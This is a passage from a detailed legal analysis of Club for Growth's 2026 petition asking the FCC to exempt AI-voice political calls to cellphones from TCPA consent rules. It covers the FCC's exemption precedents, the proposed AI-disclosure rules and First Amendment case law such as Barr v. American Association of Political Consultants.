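Courts now have more freedom to disagree with the FCC's reading of the statute, so the ruling may not settle the question. But to disagree, a judge reading the statute alone would have to explain why a software-generated voice is not artificial, which seems difficult whether the software reads a fixed script or decides what to say next.

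### Whether a human dialer makes a difference

Club for Growth's objection to the word "robocall" has some basis in ordinary usage. Many people think of a robocall as a machine dialing thousands of numbers and playing a recording, but in the calls the group described to Shepardson, a person starts the call and the voter can have a conversation.

But the consent provision doesn't use the word, so whether a call needs consent doesn't depend on the label. In 2020, the FCC considered a closer case, soundboard calls, in which a live operator listens to the person who answers and chooses which recorded clips to play in reply. The FCC decided that the operator's presence did not remove the need for consent, and it relied on that decision in its 2024 ruling.

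A soundboard operator has much more control than a person who only starts an AI call, because the operator hears each answer and picks each response. In the calls Club for Growth describes, the AI agent does both. If the operator's involvement isn't enough to avoid the voice restriction, dialing alone probably isn't either.

Club for Growth's petition asks for permission to use AI-generated voices without consent, which the group wouldn't need if its calls were already outside the consent rule. The request isn't quite an admission that the rule applies, because lawyers often ask an agency for permission they think their client doesn't need. With damages starting at $500 a call, asking would be a sensible precaution.

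A campaign could instead have a live volunteer speak first and ask whether the voter would like to talk to an AI interviewer. The voter would then agree before hearing the artificial voice, but after receiving the call. The 2024 ruling requires consent before the caller initiates a call using such a voice, so it isn't clear that consent during the call would be enough. Volunteers would also have to spend time on every answered call, and their time is much of what the campaign wanted to save.

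### The "perfunctory human being"

Press coverage has confused Club for Growth's calls with a different system. Shepardson reported that the FCC said the group's system "uses a perfunctory human being" to click a "send" button and transmit thousands of text messages an hour. Those words come from Joe Shields's separate petition about mass texting, which the FCC quoted in its September notice on the two petitions.

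The FCC's description of texting only reported what Shields had asked it to declare. The FCC did not endorse that description or apply it to Club for Growth's calls. Applying it to those calls is an easy mistake because a person starts the process in both systems.

Shields's petition concerns only the autodialer trigger. In an earlier ruling, the FCC said that a texting platform was not an autodialer if it required a person to "actively and affirmatively manually dial each recipient's number" and send each message separately. The National Law Review's *HUGE TCPA NEWS* described the ruling as good news for companies that send texts rapidly from templates.

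A worker who clicks thousands of times an hour might not satisfy that description, but Shields would still have to overcome *Duguid*. A system that texts people on a stored list and has no number generator isn't an autodialer just because its operator has little to do.

Recent history is not encouraging for Shields. In May 2026 the FCC's consumer bureau dismissed 11 older petitions, including the National Consumer Law Center's 2020 request about similar texting systems. *Duguid* had largely overshadowed that request, according to TCPAWorld's *FCC DISMISSES 11 TCPA-related PETITIONS* (2026). Shields filed his petition three days after that article appeared.

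Shields wants the FCC to require consent for more texts, while Club for Growth wants it to require consent for fewer calls. If the FCC accepted Shields's argument and applied it to phone calls too, having a person click to start AI calls might no longer be enough to keep the equipment from counting as an autodialer. Club for Growth might then need relief from both triggers, but *Duguid* makes this unlikely.

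### The proposal to make callers disclose AI

The February 2024 ruling did not require callers to tell people that a voice was AI-generated. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose this at the start of each call. When asking for consent, callers would also have to tell people that it might cover AI-generated calls.

The FCC proposed in the Federal Register to define an AI-generated call as one that uses computational or machine learning technology to produce a voice or text for communicating with someone on an outgoing call. The definition expressly included large language models, so it would clearly have covered conversational AI. The agency also asked whether it needed a definition, since it had already decided that AI voices were artificial.

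The FCC left several practical questions open. It asked whether people should give separate consent to AI calls, and whether consent that callers had already collected should remain valid. It also considered a special tone at the start of AI calls and a way for people to refuse AI voices while still accepting other recorded calls from the same organization. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use synthetic voices to communicate would be exempt from the TCPA's requirements.

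AARP and Consumer Reports supported the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024). AARP thought a disclosure would make older people more alert to fraud. Microsoft asked the FCC not to regulate AI-generated texts, arguing that people were unlikely to think a human was writing to them.

The American Association of Political Consultants, a bipartisan trade group, raised wider objections. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules* called the plan overly broad and said it would burden honest campaigns without addressing deception itself. The association argued that people can use AI honestly and can deceive voters without it. It also warned that poorer campaigns might give up AI because they could not afford legal advice or the risk of lawsuits.

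Its best example compares two campaigns that call people to remind them to vote. One uses an AI copy of the candidate's voice, with the candidate's permission, and the other plays an ordinary recording. Neither call is live, but only the first would have to begin with an AI disclosure. If the candidate approved the exact words of both, it's not obvious why voters need a warning about only one.

The association was less convincing when it said that the definition could cover a volunteer who used ChatGPT to draft a script and then called voters personally or texted them by hand. The definition may well be that broad, but the proposed disclosure duties applied only to calls that used AI-generated voices and to AI-generated texts sent with an autodialer, so the volunteer would have had nothing to disclose.

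The consultants also said that a voter might hang up before the disclosure ended. A sentence such as "This call uses an AI-generated voice" takes about three seconds, or a tenth of a thirty-second message, which is a real burden on the campaign. But if voters hang up because they learn that the voice is AI, the information matters to them. The objection is stronger if they would hang up on any preamble, because the campaign would then lose listeners over information they didn't care about.

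Saunders and Carter proposed a narrower rule that would meet part of the consultants' objection. It would require extra disclosure in conversational AI calls and in calls that clone a specific person's voice or falsely claim to come from a particular business or government body. They saw no need for it in simple informational calls, such as appointment reminders, where a person has chosen the words and the voice doesn't imitate anyone in particular. The rule would still cover Club for Growth's AI interviews, and it would cover the consultants' example of a candidate's cloned voice unless the voter had already consented to calls from that candidate.

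The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the August 2024 proposal. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a House bill, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act, that would require disclosure when robocalls use AI to imitate a human, but Congress had not passed it. For now, FCC rules require a political caller to say who is responsible for an AI call, but not to disclose that the voter is talking to a machine.

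## The FCC's power to lift the consent requirement

Political groups can lawfully make AI-voice calls to cellphones without consent only if the FCC lifts the consent requirement for them. Congress wrote that requirement into the TCPA, and the FCC repeated it in its own rules. The FCC can waive its rules for good cause, but it can lift a requirement in the statute only where Congress has allowed it to.

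### Why a waiver is not enough

The consent requirement appears in both the FCC's rules, at section 64.1200(a)(1)(iii), and the statute, at section 227(b)(1)(A)(iii). If the FCC waived only its own rule, a campaign that played a recording to a stranger's cellphone would still break the statute, and the stranger could sue for the same $500. So it matters that Club for Growth's filing "also seeks an exemption", as the FCC pointed out in its September notice. An exemption without a waiver would leave the FCC's rule in force, and people can sue over breaches of that too. The agency can prevent this by writing the exemption into its rules, as it has done with earlier ones.

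The FCC set out its test for waivers in January 2026, when it postponed part of a rule on opt-out requests. The agency may waive a rule only if special circumstances justify departing from it and doing so serves the public interest. It may also consider hardship, fairness and whether a waiver would carry out its overall policy more effectively "on an individual basis".

Club for Growth's request doesn't fit this test well. It covers every political caller rather than an individual one, and its special circumstance is an election, which happens every two years. The January waiver also covered a whole class of callers, so the FCC doesn't always insist on individual cases. But that waiver had an end date, and it delayed a requirement that had never taken effect and that the FCC was already reconsidering. Banks and consumer groups had both asked for the delay. Club for Growth wants to suspend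 a requirement that has applied since the early 1990s, and consumer groups oppose the request.

The exemption is therefore the most important part of the request. The waiver is mostly a formality if the FCC can lawfully grant the exemption, and it won't protect anyone from a lawsuit if the FCC can't.

### What the statute allows

Section 227(b)(2)(C) lets the FCC exempt cellphone calls "that are not charged to the called party" from the consent requirement. The FCC can attach whatever conditions it finds necessary "in the interest of the privacy rights this section is intended to protect". It can grant an exemption "by rule or order", so it can answer a petition without first proposing a change to its rules.

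The provision doesn't require an exempt call to be urgent or the caller to have a relationship with the recipient, and it doesn't mention politics. This leaves the FCC a lot of discretion, including to refuse, since under the law it "may" grant exemptions.

The landline provision differs because it specifically lets the FCC exempt calls "not made for a commercial purpose." Opponents could argue that Congress knew how to single out noncommercial calls and chose not to for cellphones. Club for Growth could answer that the cellphone provision needs no list of categories because it covers any call that costs the recipient nothing. Club for Growth's reading fits the wording better, but it establishes only that the FCC may consider exempting political calls.

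### Showing that a call is free

Club for Growth accepts the condition that recipients must not pay for the calls. The FCC's rules for existing exemptions also require that exempt calls not count against the recipient's plan limits on minutes or texts.

A campaign could accept this condition more easily than it could prove it had met it, because it can't see which plan a voter has. Another call costs nothing for someone with unlimited calling, but some prepaid customers still buy minutes. If a voter pays 10 cents a minute, a five-minute AI interview costs 50 cents, and the exemption would not cover that call even if it covered an identical call to a neighbor with unlimited calling.

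Companies and campaigns that send texts can pay carriers to deliver them without charging the recipient. No similar arrangement is as well known for voice calls, so a campaign would probably have to negotiate one with each carrier. It could also ask carriers which numbers have unlimited plans, but carriers have little reason to share their customers' billing details with political groups.

The easiest solution would be for the FCC to presume that calls are free, since few people now pay by the minute. This would be practical but legally risky, because under the statute the exemption depends on whether each call was charged, and some calls still are. If a campaign made 100,000 calls and 1% of them reached people who pay by the minute, those 1,000 calls could still cost it $500,000 in damages. A caller relying on an exemption would probably also have to prove in court that the exemption applied.

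Banks and clinics face the same difficulty with voice calls. They can often avoid it by texting instead, but that doesn't help a group that wants to use an AI voice.

### Who may call, whom and how often

The TRACED Act, the 2019 law that led the FCC to cap recorded calls to landlines, also requires any cellphone exemption to specify which classes of callers it covers, whom they may call and how often each caller may do so.

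The petition's limit of three calls in 30 days meets the last requirement. Congress asked for a limit on each caller, so the petition's limit complies with the TRACED Act even if many groups could each use a separate allowance, which was the objection Rouzer reported. That objection is relevant to whether the conditions protect privacy well enough, and the FCC could add a limit on the total number of calls to each voter if it found one that callers could follow. That would be difficult, because a campaign can't know how many other groups have called the same voter.

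The petition is less clear about who may call. It would cover any "calling parties" that make noncommercial political calls, which describes the calls more than the callers. The FCC's cellphone exemptions name types of organization, such as financial institutions. But its landline exemption for noncommercial calls also depends on the purpose of the call, and the FCC kept that exemption after the TRACED Act, adding a cap on the number of calls and an opt-out. Club for Growth can reasonably argue that the same kind of description should be enough for cellphones.

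The petition would apparently allow calls to anyone with a cellphone. The FCC could narrow this to registered voters in the area holding the election. Campaigns could comply fairly easily, since many already work from voter files, but pollsters who call randomly chosen numbers would lose the exemption for some of their calls. A teenager or a noncitizen might still get calls if a voter file listed a voter's old number.

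### Package, bank and health calls

The petition cites the FCC's earlier exemptions for package delivery calls as precedent, according to The Dispute Index. Swenson reported that McIntosh has also compared political calls with calls about bank accounts and doctor's appointments. The FCC exempted delivery notices in 2014 and certain bank and health calls in 2015.

The FCC's September draft order lists the four purposes the bank exemption covers: warnings of possible fraud or identity theft, notices of possible data breaches, advice on preventing or repairing the harm from a breach, and instructions for receiving a pending money transfer. The table compares the original terms of the three exemptions with the terms in the petition.

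| Type of call | Purpose | Whose number the caller may use | Limit for each caller | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery (2014) | Telling someone about a delivery | The package recipient's | One notice per package, plus up to two more if the recipient misses a delivery that needs a signature | Required, and the company must comply within a reasonable time |
| Bank alerts (2015) | The four purposes above | A customer's, if the customer supplied it | Three messages per event over three days | Required, and the bank must comply immediately |
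| Health calls (2015) | Appointments, test results, prescriptions and similar care | A patient's, if the patient supplied it | One message a day and three a week | Required, and the provider must comply immediately |
| Political calls (petition, 2026) | Any noncommercial political purpose | Anyone's | Three calls in 30 days | Automated, and the caller has up to 10 days to comply |

Club for Growth cites cellphone exemptions as precedents but took its conditions from the landline exemption, which is why its opt-out is slower. The FCC generally gives callers 10 business days to honor a request to stop, but a bank or clinic using one of the cellphone exemptions must stop immediately.

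The cellphone exemptions also generally limit voice messages to one minute. A thirty-second appeal for votes would meet that limit, but a five-minute AI interview would not. To allow the conversational calls that Club for Growth seems to want most, the FCC would therefore have to drop a limit it has applied to all three types of call.

The petition, however, would allow fewer calls than some of its precedents do. A clinic can send three messages a week, or about 13 in 30 days, which is more than four times what one political group could send. A bank that detects four suspicious events in a month can send 12 messages. Someone who orders 20 packages can get 20 notices, even if every delivery succeeds.

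### The change the FCC adopted in September

The requirement that customers supply their own numbers has caused trouble for banks. A bank might have a customer's number from a spouse, or because the customer once called from it, and still be unable to use it for an exempt fraud alert. The September draft proposed letting banks use numbers from a "reliable source", which it defined in three ways:

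- A spouse or other family member with authorized access to the account supplied the number.
- The bank obtained the number when the customer called.
- The number was in records obtained from another financial institution.

The commission kept the change when it adopted the order 3–0 on 30 September, according to Gayed (2026) in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*. The change took effect on 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. The new opt-out rules, which were still a draft in early September, took effect the same day. Because there were only three active commissioners, the 3–0 vote means that Gomez supported the order about a week before she publicly opposed the petition.

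The change helps Club for Growth a little. The draft defended the "reliable source" standard on the ground that numbers from such a source very probably belong to the customer, and it relied on opt-outs and call limits to protect privacy. A political group could argue that its voter file is a reliable source too, especially where voters put their phone numbers on their registration forms, and that it also offers an opt-out and a call limit.

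But the new standard only makes it easier for banks to reach their own account holders, whereas Club for Growth wants to reach people who have never dealt with the group. In the draft, the FCC also declined to extend the exemption to "other important customer communications", such as notices that the government has rejected a tax return. It called that request vague and outside the limited question on which it had sought comment, so it didn't permanently rule out such an exemption.

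The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) had urged the FCC to keep all its existing requirements for exempt calls, but it supported the change for banks and proposed much of the wording about family members. So although it opposes the petition, it doesn't oppose every relaxation of the rules.

The FCC is also considering a shorter deadline for honoring requests to stop calls. NCLC, the American Bankers Association and a trade group for debt collectors jointly proposed seven business days, with more time for callers who could show they needed it. Had that deadline applied to the calls in the petition, a voter could have opted out as late as 22 October, three days later than under the current limit, and been sure the calls would stop by Election Day. Comments closed on 25 November, and replies are due by 28 December.

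### How far the comparison goes

Package deliveries are the best precedent for Club for Growth. The FCC allowed delivery companies to send automated notices without the recipient's consent, even though someone who receives a gift may never have dealt with the company, which usually gets the phone number from the sender. So the FCC doesn't always require people to have given the caller their number, or even to know who the caller is.

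Political calls can be time-sensitive too. A reminder that early voting ends tomorrow is useless two days later, and some voters would probably value it more than a notice about a parcel they can already track online. The statute doesn't rank calls by importance, so it doesn't prevent the FCC from deciding that election information is worth a brief interruption.

A package-delivery notice, a bank alert or a message from a clinic concerns something happening to the person who receives it. An appeal for votes may be important, but it is about as relevant to one voter as to the next, and the group sends it mainly for its own purposes. The FCC's exemptions bar marketing even in calls from a person's own bank or doctor. An appeal for votes isn't marketing in the legal sense, but unlike a delivery notice, it is meant to persuade.

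The number of potential callers is a bigger difference. People roughly control how many delivery companies, banks and clinics might contact them, because those calls result from something they or someone they know did. They can't control how many political groups take an interest in their district. A condition that works well for one bank may work badly for 25 campaigns, even if each campaign makes fewer calls than the bank.

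A relationship with the recipient has not always been enough to get an exemption. The FCC refused to exempt calls from mortgage servicers, the companies that collect homeowners' payments, and Kelley Drye's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker* listed an application for review of that decision. Mortgage servicers call their own customers about their loans, which seems closer to what the bank exemption covers than calling a stranger about an election.

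The precedents show that the FCC can exempt useful calls that people never agreed to receive. They give much less support for the terms Club for Growth proposed. A narrower request for short voting reminders, with an immediate opt-out, would be closer to those precedents.

### Defining a political call

EPIC argued that "political calls" has no workable definition. Callers and judges would need one, because the exemption would determine whether a caller owes nothing or $500 for each call.

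Some cases are easy. A candidate asking for votes is making a political call, and a company selling hats with the candidate's name on them is making a commercial one. Others are harder:

- A drug company pays a nonprofit to urge people to call their senator about a bill on drug prices.
- A supermarket chain opposes a ballot measure that would raise its taxes.
- A pollster asks whom people will vote for, then asks which brand of truck they drive.
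- A committee raises money for a cause and spends most of it on more fundraising.

The first two calls concern public policy, but each could also serve a business interest. The third combines a political survey with market research. The caller in the last example would probably claim the exemption, although many recipients would consider the call a nuisance or worse. If the FCC gave no definition, courts would have to decide such cases one lawsuit at a time.

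In his public comparison, McIntosh treats political speech as a single category and doesn't say where it ends. A supporter of the petition could still answer EPIC by proposing limits on the exemption. As it did for banks, the FCC could list permitted purposes, such as urging a vote for or against someone on an upcoming ballot, giving voting information, and polling about the election. This list would cover most of what campaigns do and exclude the drug company's call. Or the FCC could limit the exemption to committees registered with the Federal Election Commission or a state election office. Registration would be easy to check and would define the class of callers that the TRACED Act requires, but many pollsters and nonprofits would not qualify.

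The FCC could also exempt all noncommercial calls, not just political ones, as it does for landlines. It has applied that exemption for more than 30 years without deciding what counts as political. But charities, survey firms and many other organizations could then call cellphones without consent too, adding to unwanted calls. EPIC's objection is serious, but the FCC could probably address it by writing a usable definition that leaves out some political speech. Whether the government may favor political calls over others at all is a separate constitutional question.

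### Bureau or full commission

The Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau asked for comments on the petition, and it can sometimes decide such requests itself. Its chief alone signed the January 2026 waiver extending a delay, but the commission had expressly authorized the bureau to do so. The commission has apparently given it no such authority for political calls.

FCC rules require the bureau to send novel questions of law, fact or policy to the commissioners if existing precedents don't resolve them. An exemption for political calls to cellphones seems to raise such a question, since the full commission granted the exemptions for delivery, bank and health calls. The bureau could more easily deny the petition than grant it, by saying that it doesn't meet the conditions of those precedents.

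The September draft gives some further evidence of how the commissioners see the bureau's role. It asked the bureau to make the robocall rules easier to read but did not allow it to change their substance. That limit applies only to the rewriting project, so it doesn't directly bar the bureau from ruling on a petition.

The FCC can act quickly. On 12 March 2025, banks asked it to delay the opt-out rule by one year, and it agreed 26 days later, four days before the rule was due to take effect. A vote on the petition in late October was therefore possible, though delaying a new rule is a much smaller step than creating an exemption.

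### Challenging a grant in court

Opponents could ask a federal appeals court to overturn an exemption granted by the full commission. They would have 60 days to file, as NCLC's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments in 2024/2025* explains. If the bureau granted the exemption instead, they would first have to ask the commissioners to review it. The exemption could take effect immediately, long before a court reviewed it.

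A recent case shows how such a challenge can succeed. In December 2023 the FCC announced a rule under which people could consent to recorded telemarketing calls from only one seller at a time. The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a trade group, asked the Eleventh Circuit to review the rule in its *Petition for Review* (2024). The court struck the rule down on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, holding that the FCC had exceeded its authority by attempting to redefine "prior express consent".

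That rule made consent harder to obtain, while Club for Growth wants to remove the need for it. But opponents could rely on the same principle, that the FCC must stay within the words of the statute. They would probably argue that the agency couldn't ensure the calls were free, or that it hadn't properly defined who could make them. They could also say that it hadn't explained why it was treating strangers like bank customers. The FCC could answer that last argument more easily, by giving better reasons.

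The Eleventh Circuit took about a year to decide. If the FCC had granted the petition in late October, a ruling that took as long would have come well after the election, though a court could have suspended the exemption in the meantime. Neither side currently has a decision to appeal.

Club for Growth could challenge a refusal, but the word "may" in the statute would make it hard to show that the FCC had to grant an exemption. Its better argument would be that the consent requirement itself violates the First Amendment.

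### Relying on the FCC after *McLaughlin*

Callers could not be sure that the FCC's decision would protect them, even if nobody appealed it within 60 days, because of *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a Supreme Court case about unwanted faxes.

McLaughlin had sued McKesson under the TCPA on behalf of itself and others who received the faxes. In 2019 the FCC ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court considered itself bound by that ruling and found no workable way to distinguish people with fax machines from people who used online services, so it ended the class action. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the trial court owed the FCC's interpretation "absolute deference".

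The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025, holding that trial judges in such lawsuits must interpret the statute themselves. They should give the FCC's view appropriate respect but don't have to follow it, even if nobody challenged the agency's order when it came out.

For political callers, an exemption would be safer than a declaratory ruling that conversational AI calls don't use an artificial voice. The ruling would be an interpretation of the statute, and after *McLaughlin* any voter who got a call could ask a judge to reject it. An exemption would instead use a power that Congress gave the FCC. A judge could still ask whether the exemption stayed within the statute's limits and whether the particular call was free to the recipient. How far *McLaughlin* applies to exemptions is not yet clear.

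People generally have four years to sue under the TCPA. A group that made 200,000 calls under an exemption in the last week of a campaign would face up to $100 million in basic damages if the exemption were later struck down and the courts applied that decision to past calls. A large organization might accept the risk or insure against it, but a small campaign with a cautious lawyer might keep asking for consent even after the FCC said it no longer had to.

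## The free speech argument

Club for Growth told the FCC that the current TCPA rules "chill important political speech", according to The Dispute Index. The FCC can reject this argument, but Club for Growth could repeat it in court, where judges have been considering versions of it for years.

Courts give political speech more protection than almost any other kind. Yet the consent rule stops a campaign from playing a recorded message to a cellphone without the owner's consent, while the FCC lets a delivery company do so about a parcel. Both calls interrupt the recipient, so it is hard to see how the interruption alone can justify refusing the campaign. The remaining explanation is that the government thinks delivery notices matter more than campaign messages, and the First Amendment exists largely to stop it from ranking speech in that way.

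Patriotic Veterans (2017), a nonprofit that sends recorded messages about candidates and officeholders, made a similar complaint to the Supreme Court about an Indiana law. It said the state had made the group's calls a crime because some people might find them annoying, while letting businesses make many equally annoying calls.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage legal calls. The Institute for Free Speech told the FCC in 2025 that campaigns, unlike most businesses, have ideological opponents who may sue to punish them. A campaign that wins such a case still has to pay its lawyers, perhaps in the last month before an election.

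### Content-based and content-neutral rules

Whether a speech restriction survives in court depends heavily on how it is written. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, which treat speech differently according to its subject or message. The government must show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most content-based rules fail this test.

A content-neutral rule applies no matter what the speaker says, like a ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, which means the government must show that the rule serves a significant interest, fits that interest reasonably closely, and leaves speakers other good ways to reach people. The government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option.

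A rule can be content-based without favoring one side. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about an Arizona town's limits on signs, the Supreme Court said that a ban on sound trucks used for political speech would be content-based even if it applied equally to every party.

The original 1991 consent rule looks content-neutral, since it applies whatever the call is about. Hawkins (2017) lists cases from 1995 and 2014 in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected First Amendment challenges to the TCPA. The exceptions are more vulnerable, because they often depend on the subject of the call.

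### The political consultants' case

The Supreme Court considered one of those exceptions in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). The plaintiffs were the consultants' trade group, the Democratic parties of Oregon and Washington State, and a polling firm. Like Club for Growth, they wanted to make political robocalls to cellphones without consent, so this goal is not unique to Republicans.

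Congress had added the exception in 2015 for calls that collect government debt. The plaintiffs argued that allowing those calls showed Congress no longer cared much about privacy, and that the whole cellphone ban should therefore be struck down.

A federal trial court agreed that the law was content-based but upheld it, finding a compelling interest in collecting government debt. The Fourth Circuit disagreed and struck down the debt exception, but left the ban in place. Neither side was satisfied, because the government wanted to keep the exception and the plaintiffs wanted to end the ban.

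Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the Supreme Court's lead opinion, noted that a recorded message asking people to pay their government debt was legal, while one asking them to donate to a political campaign was illegal. "That is about as content-based as it gets," he wrote. The government replied that the exception depended on who was calling, but Kavanaugh pointed out that it covered calls with a particular purpose, not every call from a debt collector. The government had already conceded that the exception could not survive strict scrutiny.

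To remedy the unequal treatment, the Court could have let political groups call too, but it stopped the debt collectors instead. Kavanaugh relied on a clause in the Communications Act that preserves the rest of the law if one provision is invalid. Even without that clause, he would have presumed that Congress wanted to keep the rest of the law, which had worked for more than 20 years before the exception existed.

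The plaintiffs objected that a court shouldn't fix a free speech violation by outlawing more speech. Kavanaugh answered that a robocall ban that applied to everyone would be constitutional. The plaintiffs also argued that the exception for debt collection showed Congress no longer wanted to protect privacy. Kavanaugh said this argument was "not without force" but rejected it, because the exception was narrow and Congress could want both to protect privacy and to collect debts.

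Six justices agreed, for differing reasons, that the debt exception was unconstitutional, and seven voted to remove it and keep the ban. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the exception failed even intermediate scrutiny, since a call about a government-backed debt is no less intrusive than one about a private debt. Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would have kept the exception because they thought regulating debt collection has little to do with political debate.

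Justice Neil Gorsuch would have ordered the government not to enforce the ban against the plaintiffs. He noted that most people no longer paid by the call, which left privacy as the government's only justification, and he didn't see how privacy could justify silencing campaigns but not debt collectors. He wrote that the plaintiffs had never asked the Court to silence anyone else, and that federal law still barred their calls "just as stoutly as it did before".

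### How *Barr* helps Club for Growth

The FCC's exemptions for delivery notices, bank alerts and health messages also depend on what a call is about. The plaintiffs in *Barr* didn't challenge them, so the Court didn't decide whether they were valid. Club for Growth could argue that they have the same defect as the debt exception, because they allow a recorded message about a package without consent but not one about an election.

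The FCC would have a better defense than the government had in *Barr*. Even Gorsuch accepted that the government might justify an exception by showing that the calls it favors are less invasive or rarer than others. The existing exemptions limit whom a caller may contact and how often, while the debt exception had no comparable limits in the statute. The FCC could say that it exempted these calls because people expect them and get relatively few, which is a more convincing reason than wanting to collect money for the government.

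Proving unequal treatment might not help Club for Growth. If a court followed *Barr*, it would probably strike down the exemptions and keep the consent rule. Club for Growth would still need consent for its political calls, and banks would also need it for the fraud alerts they now send without it.

The argument is more useful at the FCC than in court because a court that follows *Barr* will usually remove the special treatment, while the FCC can extend it to more callers. A commissioner who believes political groups deserve the same treatment as delivery companies could vote for the petition without concluding that the current rules are unconstitutional.

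To win a lawsuit for the right to make these calls without consent, Club for Growth would need to show that the consent rule is unconstitutional even when it applies to everyone. Kavanaugh wrote that such a rule is constitutional, but this is not quite a holding because only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. However, Breyer and his two colleagues also didn't think the debt exception gave any reason to doubt the general ban, and Sotomayor voted to keep the ban in place.

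The group could argue that people can now block and screen calls far more easily than in 1991, and that an opt-out would protect them while restricting less speech. That argument might succeed under strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government can keep a stricter rule if it serves privacy well and leaves campaigns other ways to reach voters. Campaigns can still use live calls, texts, mail, advertising and canvassing. These are more expensive or don't carry a voice, but courts don't usually require the government to leave open the cheapest method.

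### How *Barr* could hurt the petition

The exemption Club for Growth wants would itself depend on a call's subject, because it would cover only political calls. A campaign could play a stranger a recorded appeal for votes, but a blood bank would still owe $500 for playing the same person an appeal for donors. The blood bank could reasonably ask a court why the government favors political calls over its own.

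TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, made a related argument against the FCC's proposed disclosure rules for AI in political advertisements, saying that singling out these advertisements triggers heightened First Amendment scrutiny. TechFreedom was objecting to a burden on political speech, while Club for Growth wants a benefit for it, so applying the argument to the petition is an inference. *Barr* supports the inference because the Court struck down the debt exception for favoring one subject over others.

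An older case, *Carey v. Brown* (1980), is even closer. The Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that banned picketing outside homes but exempted labor disputes. The state said it was protecting privacy at home, but a labor picket disturbs a household about as much as any other. The importance of labor disputes to public debate did not justify the exemption, so Club for Growth might have trouble defending a political exemption by arguing that political speech is especially valuable.

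Exempting all noncommercial calls would reduce this risk. It would still treat commercial speech worse, but courts have long given commercial speech less protection. This exemption would be the safest under the First Amendment, but it would also cover the most callers.

If a court struck down a political exemption, callers who had relied on it might not be liable for their earlier calls. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that nobody should be liable for government-debt calls made while that exception was in effect. Political callers could ask for the same treatment, but Congress passed the government-debt exception, and a court might be less lenient about one the FCC had no power to grant.

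### State limits on political robocalls

Several states have their own robocall laws, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about them. The table covers four cases brought by people who wanted to send political messages.

| Case | Recorded calls the state restricted | Did the restriction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (Fourth Circuit, 2015) | South Carolina: sales calls and political calls | No |
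| *Victory Processing v. Fox* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Montana: calls for listed purposes, including sales and political campaigns | No, for political calls |
| *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (Seventh Circuit, 2017) | Indiana: most calls made without consent | Yes |
| *Gresham v. Swanson* (Eighth Circuit, 2017) | Minnesota: most calls made without consent | Yes, at a preliminary stage |

Robert Cahaly placed automated calls in six South Carolina legislative districts in September 2010, targeting Democratic incumbents. One of them complained, and a state judge issued six warrants for Cahaly's arrest, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2015). Cahaly turned himself in and sued after his release.

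South Carolina's law specifically restricted political calls but not many others, including opinion surveys and religious messages, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Selective anti-robocall statute violates First Amendment* pointed out. The Fourth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. It suggested that the state could have protected privacy by limiting calling hours, requiring callers to identify themselves, or using do-not-call lists. Of these, Club for Growth's proposed conditions include only a do-not-call list.

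A court upheld Indiana's law, which restricted more speech. It banned recorded calls unless the recipient had already consented or a live operator first obtained consent. According to Justia's *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. State of Indiana* (2017), the exceptions included messages from schools to parents and from callers who already had a business or personal relationship with the recipient.

Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion in *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Greg Zoeller* (2017), thought these exceptions depended on who was calling whom. He wrote that the law disfavored "cold calls (that is, calls to strangers)", as quoted by the National Law Review, and that the message didn't matter once someone had agreed to robocalls. He distinguished Indiana's law, which was based on consent, from South Carolina's, which depended on the message. The Supreme Court declined to hear the group's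 appeal in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Hill* (2017).

Minnesota's law resembled Indiana's but also exempted charities collecting clothes for disabled veterans. Victor Gresham, a political consultant, argued that this exemption made the law content-based. The Eighth Circuit decided that a court could remove the exemption and leave the rest of the law in place, so Gresham still couldn't make the calls. The political consultants in *Barr* got the same result three years later.

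A robocall law can still violate the First Amendment even if it allows calls made with consent. Montana required a live operator to get permission before playing a recorded message, but only on calls for certain purposes, including political ones. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in privacy, but it struck down the restriction on political calls because the state had not shown that they invaded privacy more than the calls it left unrestricted.

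Under these decisions, a state that restricts nearly all recorded calls may win in court, while one that restricts only the calls people complain about most may lose. This makes more sense if the main danger is that politicians will silence a particular kind of speech. Legislators who dislike being attacked have a reason to ban political robocalls, but they have less reason to pass a ban that also restricts their own campaigns and local businesses.

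The TCPA's cellphone rule is hard to challenge because it is much closer to Indiana's law than to South Carolina's. A political exemption would move the rule further from Indiana's model by making the need for consent depend more on the message.

### The right to be left alone

People also have an interest in not listening. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order companies to stop mailing them material they considered erotic. The Court held that a sender has no right to force material on someone who doesn't want it. Courts have used similar reasoning to uphold the National Do Not Call Registry.

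In both of those examples, however, the recipient has to act first. Club for Growth could say that its opt-out works the same way, and that the government shouldn't assume people don't want to hear about an election. It could also cite *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), in which the Court struck down an Ohio city's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. The Court thought each household should decide whether to turn visitors away. Since canvassers don't need permission to knock, the group could argue that campaigns shouldn't need it to call.

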